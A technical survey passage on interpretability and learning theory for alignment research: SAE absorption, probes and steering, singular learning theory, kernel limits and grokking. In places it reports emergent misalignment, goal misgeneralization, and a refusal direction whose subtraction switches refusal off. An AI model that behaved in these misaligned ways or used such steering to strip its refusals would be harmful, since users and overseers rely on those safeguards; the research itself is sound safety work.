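Absorption is a worse problem, in which a unit fails to respond to some examples of the feature it seems to represent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE unit that responds to most words starting with S but not to "short", which has its own unit. The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have orthogonal directions, both with strength 1. Representing them with two units incurs a penalty of 2λ. One unit that points along their sum has strength √2, so it gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE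 they tested. A unit that seems to detect deception could therefore miss some kinds of deception without any warning.

An SAE with too few units merges features that occur together, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. In one of the paper's toy cases, a general feature occurs alone 30% of the time and together with a specific one 10% of the time. The loss of a one-unit SAE is lowest when the unit points about 17° away from the general feature, towards the specific one. The reconstruction error is then 0.07, compared with 0.10 when the unit points straight at the general feature. Wider SAEs hedge less but absorb more, so no width avoids both problems. The network itself may also have merged the features. When the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had too few dimensions to store two correlated features separately, they stored only the sum, and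 no SAE could separate them.

### Evidence for and against sparse autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, which fixes the number of active units, recovered 43%, almost all of them common. This test is hard even with a known dictionary, because 20 log(3,200/20) is about 100, near the limit of compressed sensing. But when every feature was equally common, the fourth kind found 99.9% of the directions, so the data were rich enough in that case, and the other SAEs still failed. This bias towards common features is a particular problem for finding the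 rare concepts that matter for safety.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on real language models with versions that had partly random components. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. Some of the random versions still learned a good deal. In one, each direction could change during training as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the usual scores than against SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that SAEs can function well without learning reproducible features.

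SAEs have also done poorly against linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) simulated a practitioner who chose the best of several kinds of probe for each of 113 datasets. Adding probes built on SAE units to the options did not consistently improve results, even when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

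The best evidence for SAEs comes from emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used SAEs to look for the cause. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this line of work showed that single persona-like features can increase or reduce the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that such training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation in every model tested, and weakened features for refusal. Most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment, so people still had to sort through them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking selected SAE units.

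These findings are compatible. A probe needs labels, so researchers must already know which concept to look for, whereas an SAE can help them find concepts they hadn't thought of. This advantage still needs testing against simpler methods, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also expose spurious correlations and mislabelled data.

### Probes, steering vectors and inner products

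Suppose a language model has read "The keys on the table". A probe predicts whether the subject is plural by checking whether ℓ(y) is above some threshold, where ℓ is a linear function of the activation y. Adding a steering vector v to y makes the model more likely to continue with "are" than "is". While v is a vector, ℓ is a covector, which maps a vector to a number.

A probe's coefficients and the vector that a feature adds to the activation are both lists of n numbers, but they can point in different directions. Suppose that, in two dimensions, making the subject plural adds v₁ = (1, 0) to the activation, and changing the language from English to French adds v₂ = (1, 1). A linear probe for plurals that ignores the language must give 1 on v₁ and 0 on v₂, so it is ℓ(y) = y₁ − y₂, with coefficients (1, −1). But (1, −1) equals 2v₁ − v₂, so adding it to the activation makes the text less French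 as well as more plural.

An inner product pairs each covector with a vector. The usual inner product pairs ℓ with (1, −1), but one that treats v₁ and v₂ as orthogonal unit vectors pairs ℓ with v₁, the correct steering vector. Levine explains that Park, Choe and Veitch ask whether language models have a causal inner product of this kind, under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. They estimate it from the model's final matrix, which converts activations into scores for the next token.

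Arditi and colleagues found a direction in several public chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding this direction turns refusal on, and subtracting it turns refusal off.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. Suppose two components of an activation, y₁ and y₂, are equal on every input, but later layers read only y₁. A probe on y₂ will predict the output perfectly, but changing y₂ will have no effect. Researchers therefore use interventions such as activation patching, in which they replace part of an activation with its value on a different input and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

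Interventions can also show that a unit affects a model's answer even when its direction has low cosine similarity to the relevant probe. The direction of the SAE unit for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. Yet on that word, switching the unit off damaged the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other unit. After Chanin and colleagues removed the small "starts with S" component from the unit's direction, switching the unit off had no significant effect. Interventions also need controls, because any sufficiently large change to an activation may disrupt a network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses matched random changes as controls.

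### Networks that learn group operations

Nobody knows the correct internal algorithm for refusing a request, but mathematicians know several for addition. One well-studied network learns to add whole numbers modulo a prime p, as on a clock with p hours, from part of the addition table. It uses a Fourier algorithm. The network represents a as a point on a circle at angle 2πka/p for some frequency k, and combines the points for a and b to get the angle for a + b. It then scores each possible answer c by

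cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

For p = 113 and frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.9985, so a small error could change the result. Adding the scores for k = 40 widens the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.0015 to 0.089. The trained networks use several frequencies.

These networks also show grokking. They soon get every training example right but do badly on the rest of the table until much later in training. Neel Nanda and colleagues, who worked out the Fourier algorithm, found that it develops gradually while the network still relies on memorized answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then helps remove the memorized answers. Why the change takes so long is a question for theories of training.

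The algorithm extends to other finite groups, which are sets with a multiplication that is associative and reversible. A representation ρ assigns each element a matrix so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The representation is irreducible if the matrices preserve no smaller subspace except zero. The number of elements in the group equals the sum of d_ρ² over all the different irreducible representations over the complex numbers, where d_ρ is the size of the matrices in ρ.

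The group of six ways to rearrange three objects, for example, has irreducible representations of sizes 1, 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 6. For a representation ρ, a network can multiply ρ(a) by ρ(b) to get ρ(ab), then score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. With the representation of size 2, the correct answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1. The non-trivial representation of size 1 depends only on whether a rearrangement is odd or even, so three answers tie for the highest score.

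Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that trained networks use some of a group's irreducible representations. Marchetti and colleagues proved that certain networks must use them. If a network's output doesn't change when a group element shifts its input, and the network's function determines its weights up to a change of basis, then each neuron's weights must form an irreducible representation, up to a fixed linear map.

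However, no theory predicts which representations a network will learn, and the result varies with its random starting weights. Levine's open problem is to find the probability of each result, given the network's width and the strength of weight decay. Predicting what a network will learn also matters outside arithmetic, as in the coin game, where training could produce either "go to the coin" or "go right".

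### How much linear algebra a newcomer needs

Newcomers can read most empirical work and run its experiments with a first course in linear algebra. They need inner products, projections, rank, changes of basis, eigenvectors and the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into stretches along orthogonal directions. They also need linear and logistic regression, but rarely Jordan forms or the theory of determinants. Anyone who can work out the pentagon's readings and explain why a probe differs from a steering vector knows most of the necessary geometry.

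To extend the theory of superposition, researchers need concentration inequalities, convex optimization and frame theory, which studies sets that span a space with more vectors than necessary. Work on group operations requires the representation theory of finite groups, especially characters and Schur's lemma. The theory of superposition can show when a method must fail, as with features 1 and 3 of the pentagon, and how many active features a layer can hold. It doesn't yet show when minimizing the SAE loss recovers the true directions of features that occur together, which is another of Levine's open problems.

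## Algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics in singular learning theory

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same data, as "go to the coin" and "go right" did in the two-weight example. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, describes which of these settings a Bayesian learner favours, based on the geometry of the set of best weights. Alignment researchers hope to learn something from the theory about networks trained by gradient descent too.

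### When the optimum is not a bowl

Let K(w) be the average extra log loss of a model with weights w, compared with the true distribution. Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different weights always give different predictions and K rises quadratically in every direction from a single best setting. The second derivatives of K at that setting form the Fisher information matrix, and the classical Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood divides by the square root of this matrix's determinant.

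In the coin game the loss was (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Every entry of its matrix of second derivatives is 2, so the matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 0 and its determinant is zero. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1), and the loss doesn't change in that direction. A model that isn't regular is called singular, and neural networks are generally singular. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the network's output.

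Watanabe's theory replaces the determinant with the volume of the region of weight space where K(w) ≤ ε. For K = w² on [−1, 1], this region is an interval of length 2√ε. For K = a²b² on the square [−1, 1]², the best weights form two crossing lines. In the quadrant where a and b are positive, the condition is ab ≤ √ε. When a is below √ε, every b from 0 to 1 satisfies it, and this part has area √ε. When a is larger, b can be at most √ε/a, so this part has area ∫ √ε/a da from √ε to 1, or ½√ε log(1/ε). The four quadrants have equal areas, so multiplying the sum by four gives the total in the last row.

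| K | Volume where K ≤ ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2√ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| a² + b² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 2 |

At ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal region for a²b² covers 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for the ordinary bowl a² + b². In general, the volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

as ε shrinks, where λ is the learning coefficient and m the multiplicity. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2 and m = 1. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits it takes to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves.

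### Watanabe's free energy formula

The free energy of n data points is the total surprise of a Bayesian who averages over all weights according to a prior φ:

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(X₁ | w) … p(Xₙ | w) φ(w) dw.

Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions,

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term.

Sₙ is the average surprise of the true distribution on the same data, and no model can have a lower average surprise in expectation. The λ log n term is the added loss from not knowing the best weights in advance. The next term slightly reduces the total when m exceeds 1. The formula requires, among other conditions, that the error function equal its power series near every point, and the simplest version also assumes realizability.

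We can derive the penalty with a rough argument. With n data points, the learner can't reliably distinguish the true distribution from weights whose error is below about 1/n. The prior probability of such weights is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The penalty is minus the logarithm of this probability, which is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

For a²b² with n = 1,000,000, the classical penalty, (d/2) log n, is about 13.8. The singular penalty, ½ log n − log log n, is 6.9 − 2.6, or about 4.3. Counting parameters greatly overstates this model's complexity.

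The same coefficient, λ, determines how well the learner predicts new data. After n examples, the expected KL divergence of its averaged prediction from the truth is λ/n, plus smaller terms. With a million examples, λ/n is 0.0000005 nats for a²b² and twice that for the bowl.

Each neighbourhood of weight space has its own local coefficient, λ. *Patterning* (2026) builds on the fact that, among algorithms with equal loss, the posterior favours the one whose neighbourhood has the smaller λ. When losses differ, the posterior favours the solution with the smaller value of n × (excess loss) + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose a crude solution has λ = 5 and a loss 0.001 above the minimum, while an exact solution has λ = 20. The values are 0.001n + 5 log n for the crude solution and 20 log n for the exact one, so the posterior favours the crude solution until n reaches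 about 180,000, and then switches to the exact one. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

### What resolution of singularities contributes

Most error functions are more complicated than a²b². Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that a change of coordinates can turn each piece of such a function into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) … u_d^(2k_d), times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also multiplies small volumes by a factor of the form |u₁|^h₁ … |u_d|^h_d. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ), and the multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one piece that share that value.

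The function a²b² is already a product, and both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the bowl, substituting a = u and b = uv turns a² + b² into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|. For u, k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1, as in the table.

A harder case is K = (a² − b³)², whose zero set is a curve with a sharp cusp at the origin. Multiplying a by s³ and b by s² multiplies K by s¹² and areas by s⁵, so the area of the near-optimal region around the cusp shrinks like ε^(5/12), which gives λ = 5/12 there. Elsewhere on the curve, λ is 1/2. With enough data, a Bayesian learner therefore concentrates at the cusp, although every point on the curve fits equally well.

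Hironaka's proof is long and difficult, but users of the theory need only its conclusion, that λ exists and is a rational number. Since λ is defined by volume, it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and only people who calculate it by hand need to find any.

### Estimating the coefficient of a real network

For large networks, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient by sampling weights near the trained weights w\*. Lau and colleagues sample from a tempered posterior,

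p(w) ∝ exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖² ),

where Lₙ is the training loss, β = 1/log n weakens the influence of the data, and γ keeps the samples near w\*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ ( average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w\*) ).

An example with loss w² shows why this works. Let τ = nβ. If w has density proportional to exp(−τw²), the average of w² is 1/(2τ), and multiplying by τ gives 1/2, the correct coefficient. The same calculation gives 1/4 for a loss of w⁴. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so if the sampled weights raise the loss by 0.001 on average, λ̂ is about 72.

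The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes ordinary gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each one. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step and whose coefficients are known. Its estimates matched those coefficients in networks with up to 100 million weights. They then trained an image classifier, ResNet18. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered λ̂ and raised accuracy on new images, even though most runs reached zero training loss. ResNet18's true coefficient is unknown, so the estimates are only meaningful for comparing runs.

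*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) also reports that a badly chosen step size could make the SGLD sampler leave the region under study for one with lower loss. In an abstract for the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, Ronan Hitchcock calls SGLD's apparent success on very large networks surprising and poorly understood in theory.

### Developmental stages and large models

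Developmental interpretability tracks such estimates during training to find when a network acquires new internal structure. Timaeus, a research organization founded in 2023, made this one of its first projects. Lau and colleagues note that in toy networks that store features in superposition, training loss fell in steps while the local coefficient rose in steps. This resembles the switch from a crude solution to an exact one, but the free energy formula doesn't predict when these changes occur, because training steps aren't data points. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same idea to grokking and derives exact coefficients for small networks with quadratic neurons.

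Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied transformers as they acquired in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. According to Carroll, one of the team, this ability emerged in discrete stages, which researchers could detect from the geometry of the loss without prior knowledge of the model or data.

A related measure, susceptibility, measures how a component of a network responds to a change in the data, such as a larger share of computer code. *Structural Inference* (2025) used it to separate known circuits in a small language model, including one that continues repeated patterns. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. Levine cites later work that found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a version a hundred times larger, but he considers the validation of this programme preliminary.

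The most demanding test so far compares the geometry with a circuit that researchers identified independently. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Ji, Wang and Sun studied how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets. Using interventions alone, they assigned roles to 26 of its 144 components. Removing the part of the activations that tracked open brackets cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random parts of the same size had little effect.

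At the end of training, removing components with higher estimated coefficients tended to have a larger effect (rank correlation 0.64). On ordinary text containing brackets, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. Across 154 checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced that effect with the median effect across the model, so most of the correlation reflects a trend that all components share.

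They also found that standard SGLD moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the weights were held close enough to w\* to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull towards w\*. When Ji and colleagues used other methods to stay within the region where predictions hold, terms beyond ordinary curvature typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. The Fisher information alone would have given almost the same numbers. Singular geometry may matter further out, but these results don't show that it adds much to older measures of curvature near a trained network.

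### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorem describes a learner that keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, whereas training follows one path through them. In the coin game, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has λ = 1/2, so λ is no lower for "go to the coin" than for "go right", and the prior determines how the posterior is spread along the line. Gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5) because it starts at (0, 0).

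Noise may make gradient descent behave more like Bayesian inference. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies a version of noisy gradient descent with a very small learning rate. For example, the loss a⁴b² is zero on both axes, with a learning coefficient λ of 1/2 on the a-axis and 1/4 on the b-axis. If the weights start on the a-axis, noise tends to move them towards the origin, because the low-loss valley widens in that direction. Once they reach the b-axis, they stay on it. Larsson's theorem suggests that the same drift towards smaller learning coefficients occurs for any loss that locally equals its power series.

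Larsson acknowledges the result's limits. It doesn't prove that the real process converges to the one it describes, and it assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, unlike the noise from small batches. It also excludes ReLU networks and concerns the loss on a fixed dataset, while Watanabe's formula concerns growing ones. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) go further, arguing that with reasonable settings, gradient descent settles locally into a tempered posterior, corrected for regions it can't easily reach. That correction may be large. A comment on *My criticism of singular learning theory* notes that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize the table even though a solution that generalizes exists.

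Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that λ wouldn't explain good generalization even if training were Bayesian. His example is a model of polynomials with 15 parameters, but one weight is enough to make the point. Let

f(x) = (1 − w)x⁴ + w + w²(w − 1),

and suppose every training example is x = 1, y = 1. Both w = 0, which gives x⁴, and w = 1, which gives the constant 1, fit perfectly. The squared error is w⁴(w − 1)², so λ is 1/4 at x⁴ and 1/2 at the constant. The posterior increasingly favours x⁴, although most people would call the constant simpler.

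Defenders reply that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a given model, and was never meant to measure simplicity in general. One defender separates the question of how models with more parameters than data can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks do so on natural data. He thinks the theory nearly answers the first. It reduces the second to why networks have low λ on such data, which nobody has explained. Skalse accepts that his polynomial is an unusual case and expects low λ to go with simplicity in real networks, so little mathematical disagreement remains. The two sides still disagree about whether λ or the map from weights to functions is the better thing to study.

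*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a separate problem with finite data. The theorem requires an exact singularity, and with many weights its errors may be enormous at realistic sample sizes. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w² has λ = 1/2, but with a million data points the second term is hardly detectable, and the learner behaves as if λ were 1/4. Sampling can measure this effective value, which depends on the scale of measurement. Ji and colleagues saw this dependence in Pythia-1B, where the estimate kept rising as they lowered the sampling temperature.

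Levine's proposed bridge problem starts with deep linear networks, whose training dynamics theorists can solve exactly. Training pauses near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, but the local coefficient is defined only at minima. The problem is to find the right replacement and prove or disprove that it increases as the loss falls. Another of his problems is to determine whether a network for modular addition with the smallest coefficient must use the readable Fourier algorithm. The first open case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons. A counterexample would mean that geometrically simple solutions needn't be interpretable.

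### What readers, experimenters and theorem-provers need

Readers need multivariable calculus, Bayes's rule for continuous quantities and some practice with limits. Anyone who can derive the area for a²b² and the penalty of 4.3 can follow most applied papers. Some accounts avoid the geometry. *My impression of singular learning theory*, by a self-described non-expert, counts weight settings instead. Skalse learned the basics from blog posts. Seeing what the results imply is harder. In kave and Garrett's *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, kave can't see why phase transitions excite people, and a colleague who preferred their dialogue to existing introductions was still confused afterwards. One commenter on Skalse's essay had met people who wrongly believed that the theory had already explained why neural networks generalize.

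Experimenters need less geometry and more statistics than readers might expect, especially Markov chain Monte Carlo and ways to check whether a sampler has converged. Timaeus publishes a Python package, devinterp, that implements the estimator. Users still need judgement. For example, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that SGLD needed tuning before it was numerically stable. A sensible first exercise is to recover the learning coefficients 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, then try a deep linear network.

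Researchers who want to calculate learning coefficients rigorously need resolution of singularities and real-analytic geometry. The calculation is hard even for three-layer networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier formula applies only at nonsingular points of the optimal set and can be far from known values, and it gives upper bounds at the singular points. Watanabe's proofs also use the theory of random functions. Larsson's work on noisy gradient descent combines Hironaka's theorem with subanalytic geometry, geometric measure theory and the theory of diffusions, and he acknowledges using AI to help him learn new material.

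## Kernel limits, random matrices and statistical mechanics in deep learning theory

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner. Other theorists study gradient descent itself, and make the analysis tractable by assuming that the network is extremely wide, has no nonlinear steps, or is trained on random data. Alignment researchers want such a theory to predict what a network will learn, in what order, and how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, as the agent in the coin game did. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) add in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly.

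### The neural tangent kernel

A network's output f(x; w) is usually a complicated function of its weights w. Close to the starting weights w₀, it is approximately linear in them:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If this approximation holds throughout training, then training is just linear regression with the entries of ∇f as inputs, although the network can still learn nonlinear functions of x. A gradient step on an example x′ changes the output on x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel,

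K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀).

In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler study networks whose hidden layers grow infinitely wide while the depth, dataset and training time stay fixed. They prove that the kernel, which is random in a finite network, approaches a fixed limit at initialization and stays there during training. The result assumes infinitesimal training steps and a factor of 1/√width in each layer.

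A linear network with one input, always equal to 1, and n hidden neurons shows why. Its output is (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢ, where each weight starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The kernel is (1/n) Σ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²), which is close to 2 when n is large. To raise the output by 1, a gradient step adds bᵢ/(2√n) to each aᵢ and aᵢ/(2√n) to each bᵢ. If n is 10,000, a typical weight changes by only about 0.005. These 20,000 small changes all push the output in the same direction, but they hardly change the kernel.

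With squared loss, the error along each eigenvector of the kernel shrinks like e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. The error halves by time 0.35 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, and by time 35 along one with eigenvalue 0.02. Theorists can therefore calculate the order of learning in this limit from the architecture and the data before training begins.

### Lazy and rich training

Theorists call this regime lazy because the activations for a given input hardly change during training. The network therefore never learns features suited to its task, so it uses data inefficiently. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues note in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that a kernel needs about Dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in D inputs, while two-layer networks that learn features can do it with about D. For a quadratic in 100 inputs, the kernel needs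 roughly 10,000 examples and the feature-learning network 100, ignoring constants.

In the rich regime, the features do change. Dividing the output in the example above by n instead of √n produces this regime. A step that raises the output by 1 must now add bᵢ/2 to each aᵢ and aᵢ/2 to each bᵢ, however wide the network is. The average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² rises from 2 to 2.5, so the kernel changes too.

Finite networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues trained a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a "teacher" network with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions, but with a multiplier of 30 the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell.

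*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) extends the rich scaling to deep networks with the maximal update parametrization, or μP. μP sets each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that every layer changes as much as possible without the activations or outputs blowing up. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) restates the rule for the starting weights in terms of the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. This norm should be of order √(outputs/inputs), or about 2 for a layer with 100 inputs and 400 outputs.

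The rules also make large models cheaper to tune. Under μP, the best learning rate for a transformer stays nearly constant as its width grows, so engineers can tune a small model and use the same learning rate in a large one. Simon and colleagues caution that the theory concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why this works at practical widths.

### Deep linear networks and the staircase

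In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solve the training dynamics of the network y = W₂W₁x. Its output is linear in x, but its loss isn't quadratic in the weights, because the two matrices multiply each other. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and take the singular value decomposition of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Each singular value s measures the strength of one pattern in the data.

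If the starting weights line up with these patterns, each pattern evolves separately. Let p and q be its weights in the two layers, and a = pq the strength the network has learned so far. Gradient descent on ½(s − pq)² gives τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq), where τ sets the time scale. When p = q, these combine into

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀), where a₀ is the starting value. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the pattern with s = 1 reaches half height at t = 3.45 and the one with s = 0.5 at t = 6.21.

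The sum of the squared errors starts near 1.25, drops towards 0.25 as the network learns the first pattern, and then to zero as it learns the second. With these numbers the loss doesn't fully level off between the two drops. If a₀ is a millionth, the half-times are 6.9 and 13.1, and the loss is almost flat between them. The separate drops are a result of depth. A single-layer network obeys τ da/dt = s − a, so it learns half of every pattern by t = 0.69, whether the pattern is strong or weak.

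Saxe and colleagues compared the curves from their formula with simulations on data generated by a branching tree. They found that the curves closely matched linear networks with small random starting weights and roughly matched a network with a nonlinearity, though they warn that the nonlinear match probably depends on the task. In such data the strongest patterns are the broadest distinctions, so the network learns broad categories before fine ones. *Neural networks* (2023) describes similar results for how children learn concepts.

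Levine cites a theorem by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that extends the staircase to two-layer nonlinear networks when the target depends on only a few inputs. The time before each step depends on the target's leap complexity, the number of new inputs the network must combine at once. Suppose every input is randomly 1 or −1. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can learn x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. The target x₁x₂x₃ is uncorrelated with any single input or pair, so a network with small weights gets almost no signal until it combines all three.

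### Random matrices

The correlations in these formulas come from finite samples, and random matrix theory describes the resulting errors. Take n examples of d independent quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance matrix has every eigenvalue equal to 1. If n and d both grow while d/n approaches a constant γ below 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix spread out with density

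√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ), where λ± = (1 ± √γ)².

With 4,000 examples of 1,000 quantities, γ is 1/4, and the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25 even though the data have no structure.

The law helps explain how test error changes as a model grows. For linear regression on such data with label noise of variance σ², noise adds γσ² times the average of 1/λ to the test error, which comes to σ²γ/(1 − γ). This added error equals σ² when there are half as many weights as examples, and 9σ² when there are nine-tenths as many. It becomes infinite when the numbers are equal, because the smallest eigenvalue reaches zero. With more weights than examples, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and the added error falls again as σ²/(γ − 1). Theorists call this rise and fall double descent. In this regime, the learner also misses a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the signal.

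The law also gives a baseline for a network's weights. A matrix of independent random weights follows it, so eigenvalues outside the band suggest that training has added structure. But an auditor who looks only at the eigenvalues can miss weak structure. When γ = 1/4, a single direction with variance 2 produces an eigenvalue near 2.5, just outside the band, while one with variance below 1.5 produces no outlier. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices have heavy tails, far from the random baseline.

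### Statistical mechanics

Physicists describe a gas with a few averages because they can't track every molecule, and statistical mechanics treats a network's weights similarly. Loss replaces energy, and each setting of the weights gets probability proportional to e^(−loss/T), where T is a temperature. An order parameter is a number that summarizes the whole system, such as the overlap between a student network's weights and its teacher's. In a phase transition, an order parameter or another large-scale property changes abruptly as some quantity, such as the number of examples per weight, crosses a threshold.

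The perceptron, a single neuron that outputs yes or no, shows how a transition sharpens as a model grows. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a perceptron with N weights can usually fit random labels on points in general position if there are fewer than 2N points, but usually can't if there are more. With 50 weights, the probability of a fit falls gradually, from about 86% for 90 points to 17% for 110. With 500 weights, it falls from over 99.9% for 900 points to about 0.1% for 1,100. The transition becomes a true jump only in the limit of infinite N.

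To find typical behaviour, physicists often need the average of log Z over random datasets, where Z is the sum of e^(−loss/T) over all weights. The replica method rewrites this as

E[log Z] = lim (E[Zᵏ] − 1)/k as k → 0.

This identity is exact. If Z is 1 or 4 with equal probability, the average of log Z is 0.693, and the right-hand side is 0.698 at k = 0.01. The next steps are heuristic, and each can fail. Physicists compute E[Zᵏ] for whole numbers k, as if k copies of the network shared one dataset. They then extend the formula to k near 0, take the network's size to infinity before taking k to 0, and guess how similar the copies are to one another.

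Mathematicians have since proved some replica results by other methods. Michel Talagrand proved one in 2006 for a well-known model of disordered magnets, and Barbier and colleagues proved another in 2019 for the smallest possible error in a broad class of single-layer learning problems. For deep networks that learn features, many replica results remain conjectures supported by simulations.

### Theories of grokking

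Many theorists describe grokking, or delayed generalization, as a phase transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a score with a threshold can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row. If accuracy per step rises from 50% to 90%, the success rate rises from almost zero to 12%, but a further rise to 99% per step takes it to 82%.

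Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking loss. They argue that a grokking network starts out lazy, fits the training data with features that don't suit the task, and learns better features later. In their main example, a two-layer network with D inputs learns a quadratic target, and a parameter ε controls how well the initial kernel suits quadratics. Learning the target with that kernel takes about D²/(2ε) examples, or 50,000 for D = 100 and ε = 0.1. With far fewer examples, but enough to learn features, the network first fits the training data using its poorly suited initial features and generalizes later.

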